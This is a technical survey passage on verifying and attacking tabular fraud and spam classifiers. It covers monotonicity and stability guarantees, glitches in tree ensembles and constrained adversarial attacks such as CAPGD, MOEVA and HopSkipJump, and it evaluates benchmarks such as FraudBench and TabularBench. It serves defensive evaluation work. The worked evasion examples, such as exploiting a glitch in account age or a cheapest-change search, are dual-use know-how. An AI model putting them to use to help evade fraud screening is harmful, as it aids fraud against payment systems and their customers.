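A system that flags payments above a threshold cannot meet the most obvious global guarantee, that no change within the budget alters the decision on any payment. Suppose the threshold is $800 and the budget is one cent. A fraudster can cut a payment of $800.01 to $800.00, and it passes. The same problem occurs at any other threshold.

If a model gives the same decision to any two payments that differ by one cent, its decision cannot depend on the amount. $800.00 and $800.01 would get the same decision, as would $800.01 and $800.02, and so on up to any amount. In *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025) make the same point about all continuous features, writing that counterexamples are inevitable if the decision depends on one of them.

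A model can avoid this by abstaining near its decision boundary, or the operator can ask for a different property that a useful model can satisfy.

### Monotonicity

A fraud score is monotone in a feature if a more suspicious value never lowers the score, all else being equal. For a feature j whose higher values are more suspicious, such as the amount, the score F must satisfy

xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ and xᵢ = x′ᵢ for all i ≠ j ⇒ F(x) ≤ F(x′)

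for every pair of records x and x′. For account age the direction is reversed, since older accounts are less suspicious.

Monotonicity can make evasion expensive, though it does not prevent it. The fraudster has to cut the amount and lose money, or pay for an older account. Chen, Liao and colleagues used prices to choose the direction of some of their monotonicity constraints. In 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts that they collected from an underground forum, accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, and accounts with longer names cost $298. They therefore required that a longer name never lower the spam score.

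Monotonicity also means that some local certificates need very little computation. If the score is monotone in every feature the attacker can change, and each feature has its own limit, the worst case is the payment with all of those features at their least suspicious allowed values. The four-tree model is monotone in account age and amount, so for the $900 payment from a 10-day-old account, the worst case is a $700 payment from a 70-day-old account. That payment scores 0.5, so a single run of the model is enough to certify the original.

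XGBoost can enforce monotonicity during training by keeping the values on the two sides of each split in the right order. Every tree is then monotone, and so is their sum. A sum can be monotone even if some of its trees are not. In the four-tree model, tree 3 gives older accounts a higher score, but tree 1 more than cancels the increase. Checking the trees one by one would therefore not settle whether the whole model is monotone, but an exact solver would prove that it is. For neural networks, *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that checking monotonicity is as hard as certifying robustness, and that the same solvers work for both. It also says that regulation requires monotonicity in credit scoring and insurance pricing.

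The loss in accuracy varies widely. On the Twitter accounts that Chen, Liao and colleagues studied, making XGBoost monotone lowered its recall only from 87.0% to 86.7% and raised its false positive rate, the share of harmless records it flagged, from 2.3% to 2.7%. In the earthquake study, *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, XGBoost's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 69.3%. With only four features, that model had few other ways to make up for the restriction.

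Monotonicity cannot express some rules. It does not suit the hour of a payment, because later hours are not consistently more or less suspicious, or card types, which have no order. It also cannot express a rule that combines features, such as "always flag a large payment from a new account on a new device". The earthquake study used a solver to check rules of this kind, and the monotone model still broke them. One of these rules covered a part of the input space with only four training records, where test accuracy would hardly reveal a problem.

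### Limits on the effect of cheap features

Some features cost an attacker almost nothing to change. An operator can let the model use such a feature but limit its influence. Chen, Liao and colleagues call this property stability:

|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ c

whenever x and x′ differ only in the cheap feature, however large the difference.

Whether stability protects a decision depends on c. With the usual conversion from scores to probabilities, a fraud probability of 98% corresponds to a score of 3.89. On their Twitter data, Chen, Liao and colleagues set c to 8, so changing one cheap feature could in principle lower that score to −4.11, a probability under 2%. At a decision threshold of 50%, this limit protects only records with a fraud probability above 99.96%.

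Their high-confidence property is more useful for fraud detection. It requires that if the model gives a record a fraud probability of at least 0.98, no change to the cheap features can get that record passed. They train the model so that such changes never lower the score by more than 3.89. Any future payment with a probability of at least 0.98 then has the guarantee without running the verifier on it. The operator still has to measure what share of frauds score that high, and that share may fall as fraudsters adapt.

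In the Twitter experiments, the high-confidence guarantee covered changes to only one cheap-to-change feature at a time. Redundancy, a further property, sorts these cheap features into groups and requires an attacker to change features in at least two groups. Neither would be enough for the payments in IEEE-CIS, where Kireev and colleagues estimate that a fraudster can change both the device and the email domain for $0.30. The definition lets an operator treat all the cheap features as one set that the attacker can change together, but this stricter version may reduce accuracy further.

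The fifth property, small neighbourhood, limits how far the score can move when every feature changes by a small fraction of its standard deviation.

To train a model with these properties, Chen, Liao and colleagues add one tree at a time and repair the model after each addition:

1. An integer program, which contains two copies of the model's variables, searches for a pair of records that violates a property.
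2. If it finds one, the training program adds a constraint that rules out that violation.
3. The program retrains the model under all the constraints collected so far, and the search starts again.
4. When no violation remains, the program adds the next tree.

In one example, the model detects cryptojacking, in which a website secretly uses visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. The solver finds that a site running one background task gets a higher score than the same site running three. A new constraint then requires the first score to be no higher than the second. The program may fail to find a model that satisfies every constraint, but any model it returns has all the required properties.

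They tested the method on 4,000 websites, 40,000 Twitter accounts and 422,672 links posted on Twitter. The table compares some of their models with ordinary and monotone XGBoost.

| Data | Model | Properties required in training | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | XGBoost | none | 100% | 0.3% |
| Websites | new method | four (all but redundancy) | 100% | 3.2% |
| Accounts | XGBoost | none | 87.0% | 2.3% |
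| Accounts | new method | high confidence | 86.1% | 2.6% |
| Accounts | new method | all five | 81.6% | 2.4% |
| Links | XGBoost | none | 99.0% | 1.5% |
| Links | monotone XGBoost | monotonicity | 99.4% | 1.7% |
| Links | new method | high confidence | 97.6% | 5.4% |

The high-confidence model for links shows that limiting a cheap feature can be better than removing it. A tree ensemble of the same size that used only the expensive features found just 79.9% of the spam links.

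The false positives would be a serious problem in payment screening, though. A rise from 1.5% to 5.4% means 3,900 more false alarms for every 100,000 honest payments. Precision would also fall more than in these datasets, where roughly half the records are malicious.

The models were also small, with at most ten trees of depth 5. Even so, the median training time was 29 hours for accounts and three days for links, compared with one minute for ordinary XGBoost. It isn't clear that the method would work for a fraud model with hundreds of trees.

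Chen, Liao and colleagues used adversarial training to train neural networks for the same properties, but they found violations in every network on the link data.

### Lipschitz bounds and abstention

For neural networks, an operator can get a global guarantee from the steepest slope of the score. The Lipschitz constant K is the smallest number for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K × ‖x − x′‖

holds for all pairs of inputs. If a payment's score is more than Kε from the decision threshold, no change of size ε or less can alter the decision. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, build this test into the network. It gets an extra output, "abstain", which it returns whenever the score is too close to call.

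In the two-neuron network from the previous section, the score rises by 1 as the standardised amount x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat elsewhere, so K = 1. Suppose the system flags payments that score above 1, which puts the boundary at x = 0.5. For a budget of 0.2, or $50, it abstains on scores between 0.8 and 1.2, which correspond to amounts between x = 0.3 and x = 0.7, a band $100 wide.

Leino and colleagues call a model globally robust if no two records within ε of each other get different decisions, not counting abstentions. Abstaining on every record within ε/2 of the decision boundary is enough to guarantee this. If a flagged payment and a passed one were within ε of each other, the payment halfway between them would be within ε/2 of both, so the model would have to both flag and pass it, which is impossible.

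Once K is known, checking a payment takes almost no time. But the test assumes the steepest slope everywhere. A payment at x = 2 has a score of 1.5 and is $375 from the boundary, yet the test guarantees its decision only against changes of up to $125. K is also hard to compute exactly for a large network, so Leino and colleagues multiply upper bounds for the separate layers. In this network, the result is √2 × √2 = 2, which halves the guarantee to $62.50.

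Training can reduce the loss by penalising steep slopes. Leino and colleagues prove that if a model's local slopes certify a finite set of records, there is another model whose global constant certifies the same records, though training may not find it. Their networks reached 63% verified accuracy on images of handwritten digits at an L2 radius of 1.58. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) later found flaws in the software and wrote a certifier with formally verified code.

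A model that always abstains is globally robust but useless, so an operator must also check how often the model abstains and what happens to the payments it abstains on. The definition allows a fraudster to move a payment from "flag" to "abstain". If the system approves payments when the model abstains, the guarantee gives no protection against fraud. If it sends them to analysts, the guarantee holds, but fraudsters might be able to flood the analysts with borderline cases.

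The same issue arises when a guarantee depends on the model's confidence. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) compares two definitions. The stricter one requires that no change within the budget can alter a high-confidence decision, while the weaker one requires two nearby records to get the same decision only if the model is confident about both. With only the weaker guarantee, a fraudster could lower a payment's fraud probability from 0.99 to 0.45, and the payment would go through unless low-confidence decisions are sent to an analyst.

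Athavale and colleagues needed the weaker definition because even networks that seem secure often fail the stricter one. Both are hard to prove because the verifier must consider all pairs of nearby records, rather than only the records near a given one. Their method handles networks with up to 500 neurons in a layer and up to 561 inputs, while the earlier method they compare it with could handle 15 ReLU neurons. The IEEE-CIS network described in the previous section is within that range, though a proof might still fail.

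Lipschitz bounds do not work for tree ensembles, because a score that jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant K. An operator could get the same effect by running a local verifier on every incoming payment and abstaining whenever the verifier produces no certificate. This would be too slow for live payments with most ensembles, though it might be fast enough with large-spread ensembles.

### Glitches in tree ensembles

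A tree ensemble that is not monotone can reverse its decision twice within a small range of inputs. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) calls this a glitch and gives the example of a university that rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65.

A small change to the four-tree model produces a glitch. Suppose tree 3 has its threshold at 40 days instead of 30. The $900 payment on a new device then gets these scores:

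| Account age | Tree 1 | Tree 3 | Total of all four trees | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days or less | +1.0 | −0.3 | 1.7 | flag |
| over 30, up to 40 days | −0.8 | −0.3 | −0.1 | pass |
| over 40 days | −0.8 | +1.4 | 1.6 | flag |

A fraudster who discovers this can wait until an account is 31 days old and use it during the next ten days.

Formally, a glitch consists of three records x⁻, x and x⁺ that differ in one feature, with x in the middle. The score falls and then rises again, or rises and then falls. The magnitude of the glitch is

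min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)|) / (distance from x⁻ to x⁺).

For accounts that are 30, 35 and 41 days old, the two jumps are 1.8 and 1.7, so the magnitude is 1.7 / 11, or about 0.15 per day. If tree 3's threshold were at 200 days, the magnitude would fall to about 0.01 per day, but the fraudster would have 170 days to use the account. An operator should therefore not rank glitches by magnitude alone.

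Chandra and colleagues prove that finding glitches above a given magnitude is NP-complete, even when no tree is deeper than four levels. Their tool, Vikriti, uses a mixed-integer program with three copies of the model's variables, one for each record. It found glitches in all 15 models in their main test. One of these models, which predicts bankruptcy with 200 trees and 16 features, had a glitch in every feature, and each glitch took an average of about 39 seconds to find. These searches used a very low minimum magnitude, but the tool does require the middle record to get the opposite decision from the other two.

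Glitches are better evidence of a fault than ordinary failures of local robustness, many of which only show that a record is near a sensible boundary. Chandra and colleagues found 392 robustness failures around test records in one diabetes model. In 389 of them, training records with both labels were nearby, so a boundary was expected there. They found only 23 glitches in the same test. A monotone model has no glitches, so an operator who finds one in account age can retrain with a monotonicity constraint on that feature.

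A global search can also return records that nobody could have. In a model that predicts breast cancer, Vikriti found a glitch in which the predicted probability of cancer went from 0.80 to 0.29 and back up to 0.71 across three records, as one measure of cell shape rose slightly. Three oncologists confirmed the anomaly. But all three records give the standard error of the cell radius as −0.6, and a standard error cannot be negative. An operator should therefore add feasibility rules to the search before treating a glitch as a way to commit fraud.

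### Counting sensitive regions

A single counterexample shows that a global property fails, but not how widely. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) measure how widely it fails by counting sensitive regions. Each region lies between the tree ensemble's thresholds and has a constant score. A region is sensitive if changing only the chosen features, across at most a set number of thresholds, can change the score by more than a set amount.

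The paper's small example has two features with two thresholds each, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 regions. Only one pair of regions that differ by one threshold in the chosen feature has scores more than 80 apart (−15 and 70). Both regions in that pair count as sensitive, so two of the nine regions are sensitive.

A sensitive region may not contain any payments whose decision could change. In most of the tests the gap was 2. A payment whose score drops by that much, from 3.89 to 1.89, still has a fraud probability of 0.87, and most systems would still flag it.

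Counting regions one by one takes too long for larger models. XCount, a program by Naik and colleagues, splits the problem into parts and uses random samples to estimate the total without counting any region twice. In the tests, the estimate had at least a 90% chance of being within 10% of the true count. Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator might require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. At these settings, an estimate of 0.85% would pass, since the true share would be at most 0.94%. An estimate of 1.2% would fail, and one of 0.95% would be inconclusive.

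With a limit of 30 minutes per problem, XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 problems on models with 10 to 100 trees, while the next best tool solved 721. XCount solved fewer than half of the problems on models with more than 400 thresholds, so it might well fail on the 200-tree ensemble considered earlier, which has 1,400 thresholds.

The count may be more useful for comparing versions of a model. On census data, Naik and colleagues found fewer sensitive regions in models trained with a stronger penalty on complexity, although accuracy hardly changed. They had to use the same grid for all the models, because adding a threshold splits regions and so changes the count.

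Zhao and colleagues measure the volume of the input space instead of counting regions. They consider only inputs on which the model is confident and calculate the share whose decision no allowed change can alter. Their method gives lower and upper bounds on this share that tighten the longer it runs.

Neither measure gives a share of customers. Suppose a model splits account age at 10, 20 and 30 days and payment amount at $800 and $2,000, which makes 12 regions. Accounts can be up to ten years old and payments up to $10,000. The table shows two groups of regions that might be sensitive, with invented shares of payments.

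| Sensitive payments | Share of regions | Share of volume | Share of payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts over 30 days, $800 or less | 8% | 8% | 85% |
| Accounts of 30 days or less, above $2,000 | 25% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The second group has three times as many sensitive regions as the first, which makes it look more serious, but it affects very few customers. An operator can find the share of payments affected by counting how many recent ones fall in sensitive regions.

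Even that share is a poor measure of fraud risk, because fraudsters do not choose their records at random. If they learn that large payments from new accounts can pass after a cheap change, they can move all their payments into that 0.1%. A sensitive region with no past payments can still be dangerous if a fraudster can create a record there for less than the payment is worth.

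## Attacking the model under realistic constraints

When an attack on a fraud model fails, either the perturbation set contains no feasible record that gets a different decision, or the attack was too weak to find one. Much of the skill in testing these models is ruling out the second explanation.

### Attacks that follow the slope

For a neural network, software can calculate how the score responds to a tiny change in each feature. The list of these slopes is called the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard gradient attack, repeats three actions:

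1. It calculates the gradient of the loss at the current record.
2. It moves each feature a small step in the direction that increases the loss.
3. If the record has left the perturbation set, it moves the record back to the nearest point inside.

A simpler attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step as large as the whole budget.

PGD can fail on a network that is easy to evade. In the two-neuron network used earlier, the score rises from 0.5 to 1.5 as the standardised amount x goes from 0 to 1, and is flat above that. Suppose the system flags scores above 1 and the fraudster can move a payment from x = 2 by up to 1.8. Any amount below x = 0.5 passes, but the slope at x = 2 is zero, so PGD started there never moves. A random start in the perturbation set has a 22% chance of landing below x = 1, where the payment either passes already or PGD can follow the slope down until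 it does. Ten random starts raise the chance of success to about 92%.

Tabular data is also harder to attack because a gradient step usually breaks a feasibility rule. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) introduced CAPGD, a version of PGD for data with such rules. CAPGD subtracts a penalty from the loss for each broken rule, with larger penalties for larger violations. After each step, it repairs the record by recalculating any feature determined by others, such as a loan's instalment. It runs once from the original record and once from a random one, starting with large steps and halving them when the loss stops improving.

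These changes can make the attack much more effective. One network identified 68.3% of the bad loans in the Lending Club data. An earlier constrained version of PGD, which shrinks its steps on a fixed schedule, did not lower that figure, but CAPGD cut it to 0.2%.

### Attacks that only submit records

Tree ensembles have no useful gradient, so an attacker has to submit altered records and observe the outputs. These attacks differ in how they choose the next record and in whether they need the model's score or only its decision.

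MOEVA is an evolutionary search. It starts with a population of altered records, combines and mutates them, and keeps those that best meet three aims: fooling the model, staying close to the original and obeying the feasibility rules. It is slower than CAPGD but often finds evasions that CAPGD misses. Simonetto and colleagues therefore combined the two in an attack called CAA, which runs CAPGD first and then MOEVA on the records on which CAPGD failed. On the loan network above, CAA took 10 seconds, against 50 for MOEVA alone.

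Square Attack changes randomly chosen groups of features and keeps a change if it moves the score in the right direction. HopSkipJump needs only the model's decision. It finds a point on the boundary between "flag" and "pass", tests random records nearby to estimate which way the boundary runs, then uses this estimate to move closer to the original payment. Researchers designed both attacks for images, so neither accounts for card types or instalments. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) presents a decision-based attack designed for tabular data.

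The search by Kireev and colleagues, whose dollar results appeared earlier, treats every feasible record as a point in a graph and connects records that differ in one feature. From each record it takes the step with the best ratio

fall in the fraud score / cost of the change.

The three-tree model shows how this works and how it can go wrong. A €620 payment, made abroad to a new merchant, has a fraud score of 0.90, and the system blocks scores above 0.5. Suppose the fraudster can use a known merchant for €30, pay from the home country for €50, or give up €120 by cutting the amount to €500. The search proceeds as follows:

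- The known merchant lowers the score by 0.21, or 0.0070 per euro. This is the best ratio, so the search takes it.
- Paying from home now lowers the score by a further 0.17, or 0.0033 per euro. Cutting the amount would lower it by 0.36, or 0.0030 per euro. The search chooses to pay from home, and the score is 0.52.
- Only then does it cut the amount, and the payment passes at a total cost of €200.

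Using the known merchant and the lower amount would have been enough and would have cost €150. A search with a budget of €180 could spend €80 on the first two changes and have too little left for the third. Kireev and colleagues also tried keeping the 10 or 100 best candidates at each step instead of one, but this did not raise the success rate on their data.

The search also tests only a grid of values for each numerical feature, so it can miss an evasion that lies between grid points. For a tree ensemble, an operator can avoid this by testing the cheapest value in each interval between the trees' thresholds, because the score changes only at those thresholds.

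| Attack | What it needs from the model | Suitable for trees? |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, CAPGD | gradient | no |
| MOEVA | score | yes |
| Square | score | yes |
| Cost-guided graph search | score | yes |
| HopSkipJump | decision | yes |

A fraudster may see only whether a payment goes through. The operator should still use everything it knows about its own model when attacking it, because an attack that uses less information can miss evasions that a patient fraudster would eventually find.

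### FraudBench and its four protocols

FraudBench, a benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, tests how much an attack's result depends on how feasibility rules are handled. Its datasets are CCFD, IEEE-CIS, Lending Club loans and Sparkov, which contains simulated card payments. The models are a neural network with two hidden layers, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the probabilities from those two models and a logistic regression.

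Zeng and colleagues keep the model, data and budget the same and change only the protocol:

- **Unconstrained:** the attack may produce any record within the budget.
- **Filtered:** the attack is the same, but a checker afterwards discards records that break a rule.
- **Enforced:** software repairs the record after every step of the attack.
- **Enforced with a mask:** the attack also leaves immutable features alone.

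They measure performance by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking of payments scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of frauds in the data. They also count valid flips, which are feasible altered records that get a different decision from the original. The table shows averages over three runs of CAPGD against the undefended neural network, with an L∞ budget of 0.1.

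| Dataset (PR-AUC without attack) | Protocol | Valid flips | Valid share of all flips | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club (0.308) | unconstrained | 3.7 | 0.1% | 0.105 |
| | filtered | 3.7 | 100% | 0.306 |
| | enforced | 2,071.0 | 73.2% | 0.105 |
| | enforced with a mask | 2,832.3 | 100% | 0.105 |
| IEEE-CIS (0.433) | unconstrained | 0.0 | 0% | 0.075 |
| | filtered | 0.0 | – | 0.433 |
| | enforced | 93.7 | 47.4% | 0.079 |
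| | enforced with a mask | 4.3 | 100% | 0.412 |
| Sparkov (0.626) | unconstrained | 0.0 | 0% | 0.005 |
| | filtered | 0.0 | – | 0.626 |
| | enforced | 17.0 | 100% | 0.440 |
| | enforced with a mask | 13.0 | 100% | 0.501 |

On the Lending Club data, an operator who kept only the valid results of an ordinary attack would find about four evasions and might conclude that the model was safe. The attack changes the loan amount, the interest rate and the instalment separately, so the instalment almost never matches the formula that links them. When the software recalculates the instalment after each step, the number of valid evasions rises to 2,071.

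The mask raises the number of valid flips further, even though it restricts the attacker, because it makes every flip valid and barely changes the total. Dividing the valid flips by their share of all flips gives about 2,830 flips in total both with and without the mask. Without the mask, the attack probably made many flips invalid by altering credit-bureau fields in ways that broke other rules, such as the rule that a borrower cannot have more open accounts than accounts in total.

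On IEEE-CIS, the same calculation gives about 198 flips without the mask and 4.3 with it, because the attack depended on fields that a fraudster cannot edit. Zeng and colleagues conclude that feasibility and capability are separate, and that attackers' success depends on how much the features they can change overlap with those the model relies on. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) found a similar pattern. Successful evasions relied on a few influential features that were easy to change, and removing some of the attacker's options helped more than making every change harder.

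The figure of 4.3 offers limited reassurance because the attack could never change a category. A budget of 0.1 can lower the column for the true card type from 1 to 0.9 and raise another from 0 to 0.1. The repair step then sets the largest column back to 1, which restores the original card type. The evasions that Kireev and colleagues found on IEEE-CIS consisted entirely of category changes. The two studies used different models and features, but the FraudBench result omits the cheapest changes available to a fraudster.

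The count of valid flips includes any change of decision, so it may contain good loans that the model now rejects as well as frauds that it now accepts. An operator would need a separate count of frauds to work out robust recall.

CCFD served as a control. Its features are anonymised and have no known feasibility rules, so filtering changed nothing. The attack produced no flips there, and PR-AUC fell from 0.683 to 0.598. The test set, a fifth of a 10% sample, contained only about ten frauds, which explains why the results varied so much between runs.

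### Changed rankings and tested defences

Because CAPGD cannot attack XGBoost, Zeng and colleagues compared the three kinds of model with Square Attack. Each cell gives the PR-AUC under the unconstrained protocol, then under the filtered one.

| Dataset | Neural network | XGBoost | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0.651 / 0.651 | 0.774 / 0.774 | 0.728 / 0.728 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.109 / 0.432 | 0.037 / 0.548 | 0.063 / 0.516 |
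| Lending Club | 0.121 / 0.305 | 0.179 / 0.360 | 0.139 / 0.367 |
| Sparkov | 0.003 / 0.625 | 0.109 / 0.678 | 0.074 / 0.507 |

On IEEE-CIS, XGBoost is the worst model under the unconstrained protocol and the best after filtering. On the Lending Club data, the ensemble overtakes XGBoost. An operator could therefore choose a different model depending on the protocol.

Neither ranking shows an operator how well the models would withstand realistic attacks. The unconstrained scores include records that could not exist. On the three datasets with feasibility rules, the neural network's filtered scores are within 0.003 of its scores without any attack. In the CAPGD results for IEEE-CIS, no altered record was valid, yet the filtered PR-AUC is exactly the original 0.433. The software apparently restored the original record whenever the altered one was invalid, which would explain the small differences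 and mean that the filtered ranking mostly reflects performance without an attack. Zeng and colleagues did not run Square Attack with the rules enforced during the search, so FraudBench has no realistic result for XGBoost, which many fraud teams use.

They also ran HopSkipJump on XGBoost as a partial check. On CCFD it cut PR-AUC to 0.002, compared with 0.774 under Square Attack. Part of this gap could come from the budget, since HopSkipJump searches for the nearest evasion instead of staying within a fixed distance, and the paper does not mention a limit. Even so, an operator who had run only Square Attack would have judged the model much more robust.

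The defence results use the mask, except on CCFD:

| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 |
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 |

Clipping, which moves any numerical value more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit, never helped. An attack that changes features by 0.1 standard deviations rarely depends on extreme values, while genuine payments sometimes have them, so clipping may discard useful information without stopping the attack.

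Adversarial training helped on all three datasets with feasibility rules, most of all on Lending Club loans. But the network was trained on records generated by CAPGD and then tested against CAPGD with the same budget, so a different attack might have done better against it. The ensemble did well on CCFD (0.794) and very badly elsewhere (0.030 on IEEE-CIS). Because the ensemble contains XGBoost, it isn't clear how a gradient attack produced these figures.

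Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they ran each setting only three times, measured the budget in standardised units instead of money, and used a gradient attack that does not apply to XGBoost. They leave a comparison with MOEVA and CAA to later work. FraudBench contains no certificates. All its scores come from attacks, so each model's true robustness could be lower than those scores indicate, and the study puts no bound on how much lower.

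### How a weak attack makes a model look safe

The simplest mistake is stopping the attack too early. Simonetto and colleagues ran CAA on botnet detectors and varied the number of generations in its evolutionary search. The table shows the share of malicious records that three neural networks still detected.

| Generations | RLN | VIME | TabTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95.8% | 76.0% | 95.3% |
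| 100 | 94.0% | 40.8% | 95.3% |
| 200 | 24.1% | 6.0% | 95.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 95.1% |

RLN looks almost as robust as TabTransformer when the attack runs for the default 100 generations, but it catches nothing when the attack runs for 1,000. TabTransformer may be robust, or it may be vulnerable to an attack that nobody has tried on it. In contrast, raising the number of CAPGD steps from 10 to 100 never lowered accuracy by more than about four percentage points, so using ten steps was probably not FraudBench's main weakness.

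An attack's steps can also be too short. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, found that PGD did less damage than single-step FGSM, although PGD is supposed to be the stronger attack. On a network-intrusion dataset, accuracy averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations was 0.713 under FGSM, 0.761 under PGD with steps of 0.01, and 0.674 under PGD with steps of 0.1. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute PGD's weaker result to the way it moves records back into the perturbation set at small budgets. A simpler explanation is that ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.1, a third of the largest budget.

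An attack can also fail because it can't get a useful slope from the model, a problem called gradient masking. This problem is inherent to trees. The attack ZOO estimates a slope by changing one feature slightly and comparing the scores before and after. In a tree ensemble the two scores are nearly always equal, so the estimated slope is nearly always zero. Rajhans and Khawarev tested ZOO on an XGBoost model that classified 98.1% of web addresses correctly as phishing or harmless. The model's average accuracy under ZOO was 98.0%, which made it look almost perfectly robust, but its accuracy fell to 65.3% under HopSkipJump and 36.2% under Square Attack. Giving ZOO ten times as many steps did not change its result.

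They overstate the result from Square Attack by calling it the model's genuine vulnerability. None of their attacks enforced feasibility rules, and many of the features are yes-or-no facts about a web address that cannot change by 0.3 standard deviations. The model's real robustness to phishers could therefore be well above 0.362. The comparison does establish that ZOO's failure was not evidence of safety.

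The most effective attack also varies between datasets. On the intrusion data, a random forest's average accuracy was 0.184 under Square Attack and 0.844 under HopSkipJump. On CCFD, HopSkipJump was far more damaging than Square Attack. An operator who can run only one attack therefore has no reliable way to choose it in advance.

Repairing records only after an attack ends can also make a model look more robust than it is. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) present AURORA, an open-source testing tool, and try it on a tree ensemble that detects network intrusions. HopSkipJump and another decision-based method, Boundary Attack, each got the model to classify all 737 malicious records as harmless, but the altered records were neither valid nor realistic. In one run, HopSkipJump produced values as high as 247,739 in columns that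 should contain 0 or 1. After the tool repaired the records, the model still classified only 12% of those from Boundary Attack and 48% of those from HopSkipJump as harmless. The figure was 85% for A2PM, a method that changes tabular data in valid ways from the start. A2PM took less than a second, while Boundary Attack took more than six minutes.

AURORA turns such results into a score from 0 to 100, where higher means more robust. The same model scored 83 when Silva and colleagues averaged over unsuitable attacks, 65 when they averaged over suitable ones, and 13 when they used only the most effective suitable attack for each aim. The average of 65 includes ZOO, an attack that found nothing. An attacker needs only one method that works, so 13 is the relevant score, though the test allowed changes to a connection's protocol and state without checking whether the intrusion would still work.

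### Lessons from broken defences, 2018–2020

Researchers working on images met these problems first. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. They found that seven relied on masked gradients, and broke six of these completely and one partially, within the budgets the defences' designers had chosen.

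Adaptive attacks take the defence into account. Suppose an operator rounds every payment amount to the nearest €50 before a neural network scores it. The slope of the score with respect to the amount is then zero almost everywhere, so PGD fails. An adaptive attack gets the score from the real system, including the rounding, but leaves the rounding out when it calculates the slope. The resulting slope is slightly wrong but usually good enough. If a defence adds random noise or ignores features at random, the attack averages the slope over many runs.

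Athalye and colleagues also described five signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps, as FGSM did in the intrusion test.
- An attack without gradients does better than one that uses them. On the botnet data, CAPGD left the accuracy of a TabNet network at 96.1%, and MOEVA cut it to zero.
- Random sampling finds evasions that the gradient attack missed.
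- A larger budget does not lead to more evasions. On Lending Club loans, CAA left one network with 38.5% accuracy at an L2 budget of 1 and 48.9% at a budget of 5. The larger perturbation set contains the smaller one, so the true figure at 5 cannot be above 38.5%.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some records.

The last sign is reliable only if the attacker can change every feature, which may not be true of fraud models. If the bank controls some features, a model can rightly flag a payment whatever the fraudster does, as the three-tree model does at a threshold of 0.25.

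The absence of these signs does not prove that an attack was strong. Some researchers came to treat it as sufficient proof, and *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warned that the signs do not cover every case of masking. A longer checklist, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), warned that its own items were neither necessary nor sufficient. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) then broke thirteen more defences, whose designers had published their own robustness tests, by building a stronger attack for each. This cycle of new defences and stronger attacks has continued, according to a review of defences in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026).

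### TabularBench and current practice

Research on tabular data took longer to adopt shared benchmarks. TabularBench, which Simonetto and colleagues published in 2024, applies the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) to more than 200 neural networks that score credit, detect botnets, phishing and malware, or predict survival in intensive care. Its public leaderboard lets researchers compare new defences under the same feasibility rules.

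Ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to accuracy under attack. Without adversarial training, five types of network identified between 66% and 70% of the bad loans. Under attack, one still caught 53.6% and the other four between 0% and 7.9%. Robustness to attacks that ignored the rules did not predict robustness to attacks that followed them. Adversarial training raised the accuracy of one network, TabTransformer, from 7.9% to 70.3% under attack and from 69.5% to 73.9% without an attack.

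These percentages cover only the critical class, such as bad loans or phishing addresses, so they are close to recall and don't measure false alarms. On loans, adversarial training reduced TabNet's figure to 0%, meaning it approved every bad loan in the test. After the same training on phishing data, TabNet caught 99.5% of phishing addresses without an attack and 91.8% under one. Those figures don't show whether it also flagged most harmless addresses, so operators should always read a robust score alongside the false positive rate.

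The limits of TabularBench's attack also affect its scores. The leaderboard lists RLN's robust accuracy on the botnet data as 94.1%, close to the 94.0% measured after 100 generations of CAA, but running CAA for 1,000 generations reduced it to 0.0%. TabularBench therefore probably overstates RLN's robustness.

Simonetto and colleagues also tried to improve robustness with synthetic training records. The simplest method, which combines half the features of one real record with half those of another from the same class, was often but not always the best. Combining synthetic data with adversarial training made accuracy without an attack a better predictor of accuracy under attack. On loan data, the correlation between the two rose from 0.15 to 0.76.

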